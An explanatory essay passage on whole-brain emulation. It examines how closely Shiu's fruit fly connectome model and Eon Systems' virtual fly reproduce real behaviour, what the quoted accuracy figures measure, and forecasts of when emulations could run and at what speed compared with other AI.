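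Once a test reveals a fault, engineers can restore the emulation to a saved state, change a single setting and run the same moment again, which doctors cannot do with a patient. They can also compare versions with different time steps or numerical precision, which Linssen and Koene recommend for checking the simulation method. But engineers who copied a brain without understanding how its parts produce intelligence may have little idea which setting to change, and would have to use trial and error. If they make 20 repairs in sequence and must run a four-hour test after each one, testing takes just over three days at human speed, 11 months at k = 100 and nine years at k = 1,000.

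## What emulated animal brains show about fidelity

Researchers can compare models of small animals' brains with living animals, though they can't yet compare a copied human brain with its original. They build a model from a connectome, predict what will happen when particular neurons switch on or off, and then switch the same neurons in living animals. Unlike the human-sized networks with randomly chosen connections, these models can show how much of an animal's behaviour its real wiring is enough to produce.

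### A fruit fly brain built from its wiring

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned FlyWire, the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, into a running model of about 127,400 neurons. Every neuron in it is the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit. The neuron's voltage v and its synaptic input g change according to

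T · dv/dt = g − (v − V_rest) and dg/dt = −g/τ.

The voltage drifts back towards a resting level of −52 millivolts over about 20 milliseconds (T), and the input fades over about 5 milliseconds (τ). If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike raises g in each target neuron by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two, or lowers it by the same amount if the firing neuron releases an inhibitory transmitter rather than an excitatory one. By these equations, a resting neuron fires only if spikes reach about 160 of its excitatory synapses at once.

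Shiu and colleagues took the wiring from the connectome, the transmitters from software predictions based on microscope images, and the other values from earlier studies. They adjusted only one number, the 0.275 millivolts used for all 50 million synapses. The model received no training, and its neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them.

Shiu and colleagues tested their model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire. Stimulating those on one side activated the MN9 on the opposite side more strongly, which fits the way real flies curve the proboscis towards food. Strong sugar input activated MN9 in every run with the correct wiring, but in only 1 run out of 100 after the connection strengths were randomly shuffled, so the result depends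 on this brain's particular wiring.

The model also made a new prediction about taste neurons known as Ir94e. Earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to mildly salty food, but in the model they suppressed MN9. The suppression was too weak to cancel a strong sugar signal, whereas bitter-sensing neurons did cancel it. Shiu and colleagues then used light to activate each group in living flies. As predicted, both groups reduced the response to weak sugar, but only the bitter-sensing neurons blocked the response to strong sugar.

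A second test used the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same cell in this circuit, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, despite the second group's direct connections, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. The second group also appears to excite neurons that inhibit the cell, which would explain the difference, but nobody had yet confirmed that in a fly.

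### What the 91% and 95% figures measure

Press reports often quote an accuracy of 91% or 95% for this model. Eon Systems claimed in its announcement of a simulated fly, reposted by Human Progress, that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". Futurism repeated the figure in *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Shiu and colleagues do not give that figure in their paper, but it matches the result of one experiment they report.

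Researchers activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and recorded whether the fly lifted its proboscis. They compared the results with whether the motor neuron MN9 fired in the model.

| | Fly lifted its proboscis | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a lift | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lift | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Answering "no lift" every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%, because most types have no effect on the proboscis. The model's positive predictions are stronger evidence of its accuracy, since 10 of the 11 were correct and picking 11 types at random would give only one or two. It missed 4 of the 14 types that do lift the proboscis.

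The 91% figure covers all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested, including these 106. Without them, accuracy falls to 84%. Most of the predictions answer simple questions, such as whether a neuron responds to sugar or whether silencing it reduces feeding. Neither percentage measures how closely the model's firing or movements match a fly's. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

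The model's mistakes have identifiable causes. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but does nothing in the model. Phantom is probably inhibitory and may work by silencing another inhibitory neuron, which would release the feeding circuit. The model cannot reproduce this because all its neurons start out silent. The model also failed to predict that feeding depends on a cell type called Usnea. When the experimenters disabled a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides (small proteins that carry signals between neurons), flies fed as poorly as when Usnea was silenced. The model has no neuropeptides, and the connectome does not show what they do.

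### Eon Systems and the "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to groom and then eats. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, worked on the project.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the demonstration works. Events in the virtual world stimulate chosen sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model, which then runs for 15 milliseconds. The program reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body, and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". The body moves for 15 milliseconds, its senses change, and the cycle repeats.

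| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Brain | Shiu's 2024 model, built from the connectome |
| Visual system | An existing model whose activity barely affected the fly's behaviour |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, an existing physics model with 87 joints |
| Leg movements for walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Links from senses to brain and from brain to body | Chosen by hand |
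| Nerve cord, which coordinates the legs in a real fly | Not simulated |

A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, so the handful in the demonstration gives the brain model very little control. The model can start and steer walking, but it does not determine where each leg should go. Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair for a research tool, but the model leaves out too much of what the fly's nervous system does to support a claim to have copied a fly.

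Eon released code for the brain model, which Shiu's team had already described in 2024. The new part was the link between brain and body, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had not released it. A blogger who was annoyed by this spent about three days rebuilding at least part of the system from Eon's description, according to *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*

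The main criticism is that the video would look much the same without the brain. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests replacing the connectome with a short script that tells the fly to groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The trained controllers would still make the fly look lifelike. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with trained controllers can hide a brain model's errors, because it turns even badly timed signals into a normal step. The foundation argues that testers should compare the model's internal activity with a living fly's instead of checking whether the virtual fly reaches its food.

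*The digital sphinx* supports the critics with a deliberately absurd animal, a worm's connectome connected to the body of a fly. Researchers linked the body's sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random and trained an artificial network to convert the output of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The result walked realistically, although worms have no legs. The sphinx differs from Eon's system because its training took place in the link between brain and body. But it shows that lifelike movement is very weak evidence for a brain model when a trained component produces the movement.

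Eon's written account is much more cautious than Andregg's post. It describes the fly as a work in progress and does not treat it as proof that structure alone can recover everything a fly does. The brain model did contribute, by selecting behaviours through the feeding and grooming circuits that Shiu's team had tested in living flies. Rerunning the demonstration with shuffled wiring would show how much this selection depended on the connectome, but the account describes no such comparison.

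Andregg has since argued that uploading comes in levels. The critics reply that, by this standard, Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload, and so is any model that uses anatomical wiring.

### The male fly and the video games

The male fly connectome of September 2026 could fill one of the gaps in Eon's system. It includes the nerve cord, so modellers can now trace the path from the eyes to the neurons that move the legs. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) calls the nerve cord a potential game changer for simulations because modellers can use it to connect a simulated brain to a virtual body.

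The map's first well-known uses were in video games. Google announced it on 3 September, and by the following Monday programmers were showing it being trained to play Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. In the Doom project, according to Gizmodo, each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, a program maps neural activity to the game's controls, and damage to the player stimulates two dopamine cells as reinforcement. In a video from the Super Mario 64 project, Mario jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls.

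Mineault looked for the source code behind such demonstrations and concluded that most of those he could check do not show a full loop from sensation to action. One appeared to show a fly playing Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music. The demonstration's author acknowledged that the system was overtrained on a single track and failed on others. The system made little use of visual input, so it had in effect memorised a routine.

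Other projects train a flexible program to interpret the connectome's activity. That program can itself learn to play the game, much as the trained network in the sphinx learned to walk. Some projects also use backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks, to adjust values inside the connectome model until it plays well. The wiring then serves as the layout of an ordinary AI system, and a good score is little evidence of what the fly's brain would have done. Mineault still welcomes the experiments and thinks some may lead to real science, but he regards a full loop through an intact connectome as an unsolved research problem.

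### Worms and fish

The nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its wiring has been available since 1986, yet nobody has produced a convincing digital worm. The original map combined tissue from several animals and recorded about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. Researchers have since made about ten more worm connectomes, so a shortage of wiring diagrams does not explain the slow progress.

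OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, combines the worm's wiring with models of ion channels, muscles and the body. Its simulated worm can crawl, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that the body sends no sensory feedback to the nervous system. Finding food by smell, seeking a preferred temperature and learning are still goals. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, adds sensory feedback, and its worm moves in a realistic zigzag. Schons calls the behaviour of these models "limited and often inaccurate", but points out that the projects had little money.

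The worm models lack measurements of what the neurons do. Most worm neurons probably send graded signals instead of spikes, so modellers cannot use the simple firing rule that worked in the fly. Experimenters have recorded only a small share of the worm's ion channels directly, and OpenWorm has to infer the rest from other species.

A wiring diagram also leaves out many of the signals. Randi's team stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those the anatomy suggested, because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have matched 461 pairs of peptide and receptor. A simple model may have done better in the much larger fly brain because Shiu's team tested fast responses that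 depend mainly on synapses.

Some researchers predict the worm's activity without modelling its biology, which makes their models simulations rather than emulations. Simeon's team trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best could forecast activity for up to about 20 seconds.

Zebrafish larvae offer better recordings but still lack a finished connectome. Models based on partial wiring have accurately predicted the activity of a circuit that holds the eyes in position. The simZFish model combines a simple neural network with a body and a visual system to reproduce the fish's habit of swimming along with moving scenery, and its builders made a robot version that swims in water. A benchmark called ZAPBench tests how well programs can forecast the firing of more than 70,000 neurons across the brain from their past activity. Once the same fish's wiring is fully mapped,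 modellers can test whether knowing it improves the forecasts.

### Whether wiring determines activity

The strongest evidence that wiring can predict activity comes from the fly's visual system. In 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues modelled 64 types of cell that help the fly detect motion. They fixed the connections to match the connectome and trained the cells' unknown properties until the network could perform a visual task. The network's activity then matched recordings from living flies across many experiments.

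NeurIPS's talk summary *Simulating the brain and body of the fruit fly* says these predictions used only connectivity measured in a dead brain. That was the only biological measurement, but the training task also supplied information. Training worked because the researchers knew what the circuit was for. Nobody could write down a comparable task for most of the human brain, and one of the main attractions of emulation is that it should not require one.

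A wiring diagram alone may not be enough to predict how a circuit behaves. Suppose two neurons excite each other through ten synapses in each direction. At each step, a neuron's activity is 10s times the other's previous activity, where s is the strength of one synapse. If s is 0.05, activity halves at every step, and less than a thousandth remains after ten steps. If s is 0.1, activity never fades, so the pair can hold a memory. A connectome that counts synapses without measuring their strength would look the same in both cases.

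Recording either neuron for a few steps would show which case is correct and let the experimenter work out the other neuron's activity. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar reached a similar conclusion about larger networks in 2025. They found that networks with the same wiring can behave differently, but that recording some of the neurons lets researchers predict the activity of the rest. Shiu and colleagues also cite studies of worms and of a small circuit that controls the stomach in crustaceans, which found that wiring narrows down how a circuit might work but doesn't fully determine it.

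This is promising for emulating animals whose neurons experimenters can record before the scan. In a human brain, they could probably record only a tiny fraction of the neurons, and nobody knows how many would be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning the relation between structure and function in small animals, using molecular labels as well as wiring, and then applying it to mammals. Nobody has shown that the relation is similar enough across species for this to work.

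### The fly model and the minimum for an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues use the term "minimal brain emulation" for a model with the least biological detail they would accept as an emulation. The table applies Schons's plain version of the requirements to Shiu's model.

| Requirement | Shiu's fly model |
|---|---|
| Verified wiring diagram of all neurons | Mostly met for the brain, but without gap junctions or the nerve cord |
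| Diverse neurons and non-neuronal cells | Not met: neurons differ only in their connections and transmitters |
| Connections that grow and disappear | Not met: the wiring is fixed |
| Neurons with many compartments | Not met: point neurons |
| Several interacting neuromodulators | Not met |
| Timing in milliseconds or finer | Partly met: it times single spikes, but precise dynamics may be wrong |
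| Virtual body | Not in the 2024 model; Eon added one with hand-chosen links |

The model counts as "whole brain" because its 127,400 neurons are about 91% of the 139,255 in the finished map, just above the 90% threshold. It falls well short of a minimal emulation, but it still predicted which neurons make a fly feed or groom. A model can therefore reproduce some behaviour even if it leaves out learning, realistic neurons and most of the brain's chemistry.

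The fly emulation reproduced behaviours that flies hardly need to learn. Mineault points out that fly brains are wired much alike and that this wiring drives their function, whereas learning shapes much more of what the mammalian cortex does. A rule that treats every synapse as equally strong can capture a reflex that all flies share, but it would probably lose what a particular person has learned.

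Shiu's team also tested the model's predictions on flies other than the one that supplied the connectome. The results support a model of flies in general, but they give no evidence that the model kept anything the original fly had learned. In the Roadmap's terms, this is a step towards a generic emulation (level 4) and doesn't test individual emulation (level 5).

Speed is not the obstacle in any of this work. Schons says that a modern laptop can comfortably run an insect-scale brain, and a faster computer would not correct the mistake about Usnea. A human emulation could likewise reach k = 1 and still be a poor copy.

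Testers of a human emulation would also have to watch for the problem that misled viewers of Eon's video. If engineers used a language model to turn a crude brain model's output into sentences, the emulation would speak fluently however little the brain model contributed. Testers could check by shuffling the brain model's connections and repeating the conversation. If the answers stayed just as good, they must have come from the language model.

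## Whether the first human emulations would be slow, and for how long

The scan of a human brain, the method for turning it into a model and the computer to run it are unlikely to be ready in the same year. Whichever arrives last will largely determine how fast the first emulation runs. If computing arrives last, the builders will have a finished model but no machine that can run it at human speed. They can wait, or they can start it at k = 100 or k = 1,000 and speed it up as they buy better computers. If scanning or modelling arrives last, computers will have kept improving in the meantime, and the first working emulation may run at human speed or faster.

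### Spare hardware and early warning

Shulman and Sandberg applied this reasoning to AI in general in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), which examined a popular argument that cheap computers as powerful as a brain would lead to human-level AI within a few decades. Sandberg pointed out in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post summarising their talk, that computers had become a billion times more powerful since 1970 and twenty times as many people worked in computer science, but AI had not improved nearly as much. A lack of ideas might therefore be holding AI back more than a lack of hardware.

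If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer anyone can afford, with nothing left over for copies or extra speed. But if software is the obstacle, computers will be far more powerful than the AI needs by the time somebody writes the software. Shulman and Sandberg call this surplus a "hardware overhang". It would let the owners run many copies at once or a few very fast ones.

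Sandberg notes that an overhang could build up for emulation too. In 2010 he thought that reaching human-level AI through emulations limited by computing power might be safer, because their effects would grow only as fast as computers improved. But if neuroscience turned out to be the last obstacle, emulation would bring the same sudden jump as other AI.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also says that the order in which the technologies arrive affects how much warning people would get. If computing comes last, the public would see emulations of larger and larger animals first. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, and Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that mouse emulations would become affordable 11 to 19 years before human ones at the same level of detail. For macaques, which have 14% as many synapses as humans, the gap is three to five years. If modelling comes last, small projects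 with modest computers could move from simple animals to humans very quickly.

### Conflicting expectations in the Roadmap

In their chapter on neural simulation, Sandberg and Bostrom write that even early emulations will likely be "close to real-time". But in their closing discussion, they name computing power for real-time simulation and money for scanning facilities as the factors most likely to hold the work back.

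The optimistic statement rests on how researchers choose their simulations. Most of the simulations the Roadmap surveyed ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than biology, and a few ran close to real time. Sandberg and Bostrom attribute this to modellers choosing networks that fit their computers and runs that finish in a tolerable time. The builders of a human emulation can reduce the detail or shorten the run, but they can't emulate a person with a tenth of the neurons.

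The two expectations are compatible if builders refuse to run slow emulations, because a shortage of computing would then delay the first emulation instead of slowing it down. But a team that wants to be first has a strong reason to accept a slow one. Under the Roadmap's price trends, computing per dollar increases tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, so a team that accepts a slowdown of k = 1,000 can start 11 to 19 years earlier. Raising the computing budget from $1 million to $1 billion would save the same amount of time.

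### Forecasts of a date

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy enough processing power to run a human emulation in real time. They used one trend for ordinary computers and a faster one for supercomputers. Their supercomputer dates appear to start from Roadrunner, a 2008 machine that cost about $100 million, so they are too early for a $1 million budget. The last column shows those dates recalculated with the Roadmap's formula for supercomputer prices.

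| Level of detail | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers, as printed | Supercomputers, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6. Metabolome | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |

Actual prices seem to lie between the two trends. If a GPU with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOPS costs $30,000, then $1 million buys 33 of them, or 3.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS. For 2026, the ordinary-computer trend gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS and the supercomputer trend gives about 8 × 10¹⁷.

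These dates concern only computing. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, forecast all the requirements together. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts how often each result occurs. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios, each with its own values for the following:

- the level of detail needed, centred on detailed electrophysiology (around level 5) with a standard deviation of one level, which determines the computing demand;
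- the money available for the computer, from $1 million to $1 billion;
- the future growth of computing power per dollar, from a curve fitted to historical data that eventually levels off;
- the year in which large-scale scanning research begins, at some point in the next 30 years, and the time it then takes, typically about a decade;
- the time neuroscientists need to learn how to turn scans into working models, which varies much more widely.

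In each scenario, an emulation arrives when the last requirement is met. Sandberg repeated the exercise with different historical data and growth that never levels off.

| Assumption about computing | Median date | Middle half of scenarios | Scenarios in which hardware arrives last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version, growth levels off | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 56% |
| Older data, growth levels off | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 32% |
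| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Most |

The steady-growth curve gives the latest dates because it follows the slower long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. In the main version, neuroscience is the last to be ready in 35% of scenarios and scanning in 8%. Only 2.4% of the successful scenarios produce an emulation before 2040. The medians leave out scenarios that fail. Computers never become good enough in 20% of the main version's scenarios, or in 51% of those that use the older data.

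Sandberg warns that the model mostly combines his own guesses. The share of scenarios in which hardware arrives last is especially fragile, since it falls from 56% to 32% with a different data set.

In Sandberg's model, an emulation arrives only when it can run in real time. He notes that a project willing to accept a slower emulation could succeed earlier, but he did not model that. In the 56% of scenarios where hardware arrives last, the scan and the brain model are ready beforehand, so somebody could run a slow emulation in the meantime. Suppose they are ready ten years before the hardware, and computing power per dollar doubles every two years. The builders are then five doublings short, so their first emulation runs 32 times slower than real time (k = 2⁵ = 32).

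How much computing is available for the first emulations depends on which technology arrives last. When hardware arrives last, $1 million buys at most one real-time emulation and sometimes only a thousandth of one. When scanning or neuroscience arrives last, $1 million most often buys up to a thousand, but in a quarter of cases several billion or more. Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take those extremes, which occur when the brain is simple and the breakthrough comes late.

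### Whether data or computing will come last

By 2025, the evidence suggested that the bottleneck was data. Zanichelli and colleagues describe brain models as "severely data-constrained" and treat this as a more fundamental limit than hardware. They report that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm connectome and roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Researchers also lack the recordings and molecular labels needed to turn such a map into a working model. By contrast, computers can already run simplified networks with as many neurons as a human brain.

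If emulations need finer biological detail, computing could be the last obstacle after all. The earlier estimate covered how many 80-gigabyte GPUs could hold a simplified emulation and how fast they would run it. The table below extends that estimate to more detailed models.

| Model of a human brain | Memory | GPUs needed to hold it | k at full peak | k at 1% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified neurons (2025 estimate) | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | 0.4 | 40 |
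| Level 5, electrophysiology | 10 petabytes | 125,000 | 80 | 8,000 |
| Level 6, metabolome | 1,000 petabytes | 12.5 million | 800 | 80,000 |

An emulation built from simplified neurons would run somewhere near human speed on any group of GPUs with enough memory to hold it. A shortage of GPUs would therefore be more likely to prevent that emulation from running at all than to make it thousands of times slower. More detailed neuron models need far more arithmetic for each byte they store, so a machine could have enough memory for one and still run it extremely slowly.

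More detail would also delay the scan and the model, because researchers would have to measure more of the brain's chemistry. If this work took 20 years and the hardware trends cited by Zanichelli and colleagues continued, processing speed would grow about 59,000-fold, memory bandwidth 110-fold and link bandwidth 29-fold. A level 5 emulation that would run at k = 8,000 on today's GPUs would then run faster than a person if arithmetic were the only limit. But k would still be 73 if it fell only as fast as memory bandwidth grew, and about 280 if it fell only as fast as link bandwidth grew.

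The first human emulation will probably run near human speed if modeling each neuron with a few compartments is enough. It could be tens or hundreds of times slower if each neuron needs thousands of compartments, and slower still if the model must also include metabolism. These estimates would be too optimistic if hardware progress levels off, as Sandberg assumes it eventually will.

### How long catching up would take

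If the useful speed of computers doubles every d years, an emulation that starts with a slowdown factor of k reaches real time after

T = d × log₂(k) years.

At k = 1,000 this is about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The doubling time depends on which part of the computer limits the speed. On the same trends, processing speed doubles about every 1.3 years, memory bandwidth about every 2.9 years and link bandwidth about every 4.1 years.

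| Starting k | Years to real time if arithmetic is the limit | If memory bandwidth is the limit | If links are the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| 100 | 8 | 20 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 29 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 17 | 39 | 55 |

Besides using faster chips, builders can buy more of them, as long as the links between them are fast enough, and remove unnecessary detail from the emulation. If removing detail cut the computing twentyfold, k would fall from 1,000 to 50, which would save more than four doublings. Researchers could use animal emulations to find some of the unnecessary detail before running a human one.

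An emulation that starts at k = 1,000 would experience little of the wait to reach real time, even if its owners moved it to better hardware as soon as any became available. At the fastest doubling time, the wait would last 12.6 years, but the emulation would experience less than two subjective years, with only about 20 days of that in the first half of the wait.

Starting early therefore gains little on long projects. An emulation started immediately would take about eleven and a half years to finish a task that needs one subjective year. If its owners left it switched off for the first six years or so, they would get the result only about five weeks later and would save those years of hardware costs.

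### Emulation against other kinds of AI

Emulation now looks unlikely to be the first route to human-level AI. As of October 2026, nobody has convincingly emulated a worm, while AI systems trained on text and code already write software and solve difficult mathematical problems. Sandberg and Bostrom recognised in 2008 that other kinds of AI might arrive first. They thought this would remove some of the reasons for emulating brains but could also speed up the neuroscience.

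Even very capable AI could not make a human emulation overnight. Someone would still have to preserve, stain and photograph an entire brain. Experiments on how neurons change would take months, partly because lab-grown neurons need time to mature. The builders would also want to test the process on mice before using it on a person, since scanning destroys the brain and they could not scan it again for anything they had missed.

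Cost is the other problem. Suppose a simplified human emulation occupies 25,000 GPUs and each rents for $2 an hour. At k = 1, an hour of its thought costs $50,000, or 250 times as much as an hour from a professional who charges $200. At k = 40, the emulation occupies the same memory for 40 times as long, so an hour of its thought costs 10,000 times as much as the professional's. If the Roadmap's trend for memory prices held, a 250-fold difference would disappear in about 11 or 12 years.

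Other AI would become cheaper over the same period. If Carlsmith is right that 10¹⁵ FLOPS is probably enough to match what a brain can do, those 25,000 GPUs could run thousands of human-level AI systems instead of one emulation, once the software existed.

An emulation might still be worth its price for work that requires a human mind. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that AI with a brain's architecture would be easier to align with human values. A trusted person's emulation could, for example, supervise other AI systems. At k = 40, though, those systems could act many times before the emulation had thought through one decision. Its owners would also have to know that copying had not altered the person's judgement.

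Emulation would be more likely to matter if other AI stalled or governments banned further development of it. A ban would have to last until emulation arrived. Suppose a human emulation is 20 years away, and a ban has the same chance of collapsing in each year it is still in force and lasts ten years on average. The chance that it survives for 20 years is about e⁻², or 14%.

### A hedge against stalled progress

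*A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024), published by the Carboncopies Foundation, bases its argument on the possibility that other AI will stall. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Koene starts from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected the effective computing power behind AI to grow about 100,000-fold in four years. Aschenbrenner's estimate included bigger budgets, specialised chips and better algorithms, and he noted that much of this growth can happen only once. For example, few buyers could afford a computer costing more than $1 trillion.

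Koene argues that if AI still falls short of humans at that point, making it larger will cost more than hiring people to do the same work. Further progress would then depend on new ideas, which may have to come from studying the brain. He prefers emulation to neuroscience in general because the important ideas may concern how different brain regions work together. A model of one brain's circuits would also let researchers follow a single thought from beginning to end.

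The stall that Koene wants to insure against had not happened by October 2026, when companies were still increasing their spending on AI and their systems were still improving. But emulation would have to be ready before a stall to serve as insurance, and brain research takes decades. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

Speed hardly matters for this purpose. At k = 1,000, a researcher who wants to study one second of brain activity waits about 17 minutes. Researchers might find the useful ideas in a fairly accurate model of several connected regions, even if that model could never do a person's job. Koene's argument therefore supports mapping and modelling brains more strongly than it supports emulated people as a form of AI.

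### Whether partial models would speed up other AI

Ideas from brain research could also reach AI developers long before anyone had a working emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that if engineers could efficiently simulate the small circuits and learning rules of the cortex, they might have a general-purpose learning system. A developer can use a single mechanism, whereas an emulation needs nearly all of them to be right. A project could therefore improve other AI for years before its results were good enough to copy a person.

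Emulation research might speed up the development of other kinds of AI, which is a serious objection to supporting emulation as a safer alternative. A project that needed thousands of staff would find it difficult to keep its work secret until it was finished. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the brain data would add to the problem, since it could make a model more capable without making it more like the person being emulated.

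In 2010 Sandberg thought such a spillover might be relatively good. If missing ideas were holding AI back, emulation research could supply them early, while computers were still too weak for a sudden jump. That reasoning is less reassuring in 2026, because companies own clusters of 100,000 GPUs and a much more efficient learning method discovered now would have plenty of spare hardware to run on.

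How much would spill over is uncertain. Early artificial neural networks borrowed from neuroscience, but most of the advances behind today's language models came from engineering and mathematics. If brains contain no methods that AI developers lack and could use, the worry disappears, and so does the value of Koene's hedge. The risk also varies with the type of research. A wiring diagram alone does not show how synapses change with experience, so mapping the brain would help AI developers less than working out the rules of plasticity. But a human emulation would need those rules to learn.
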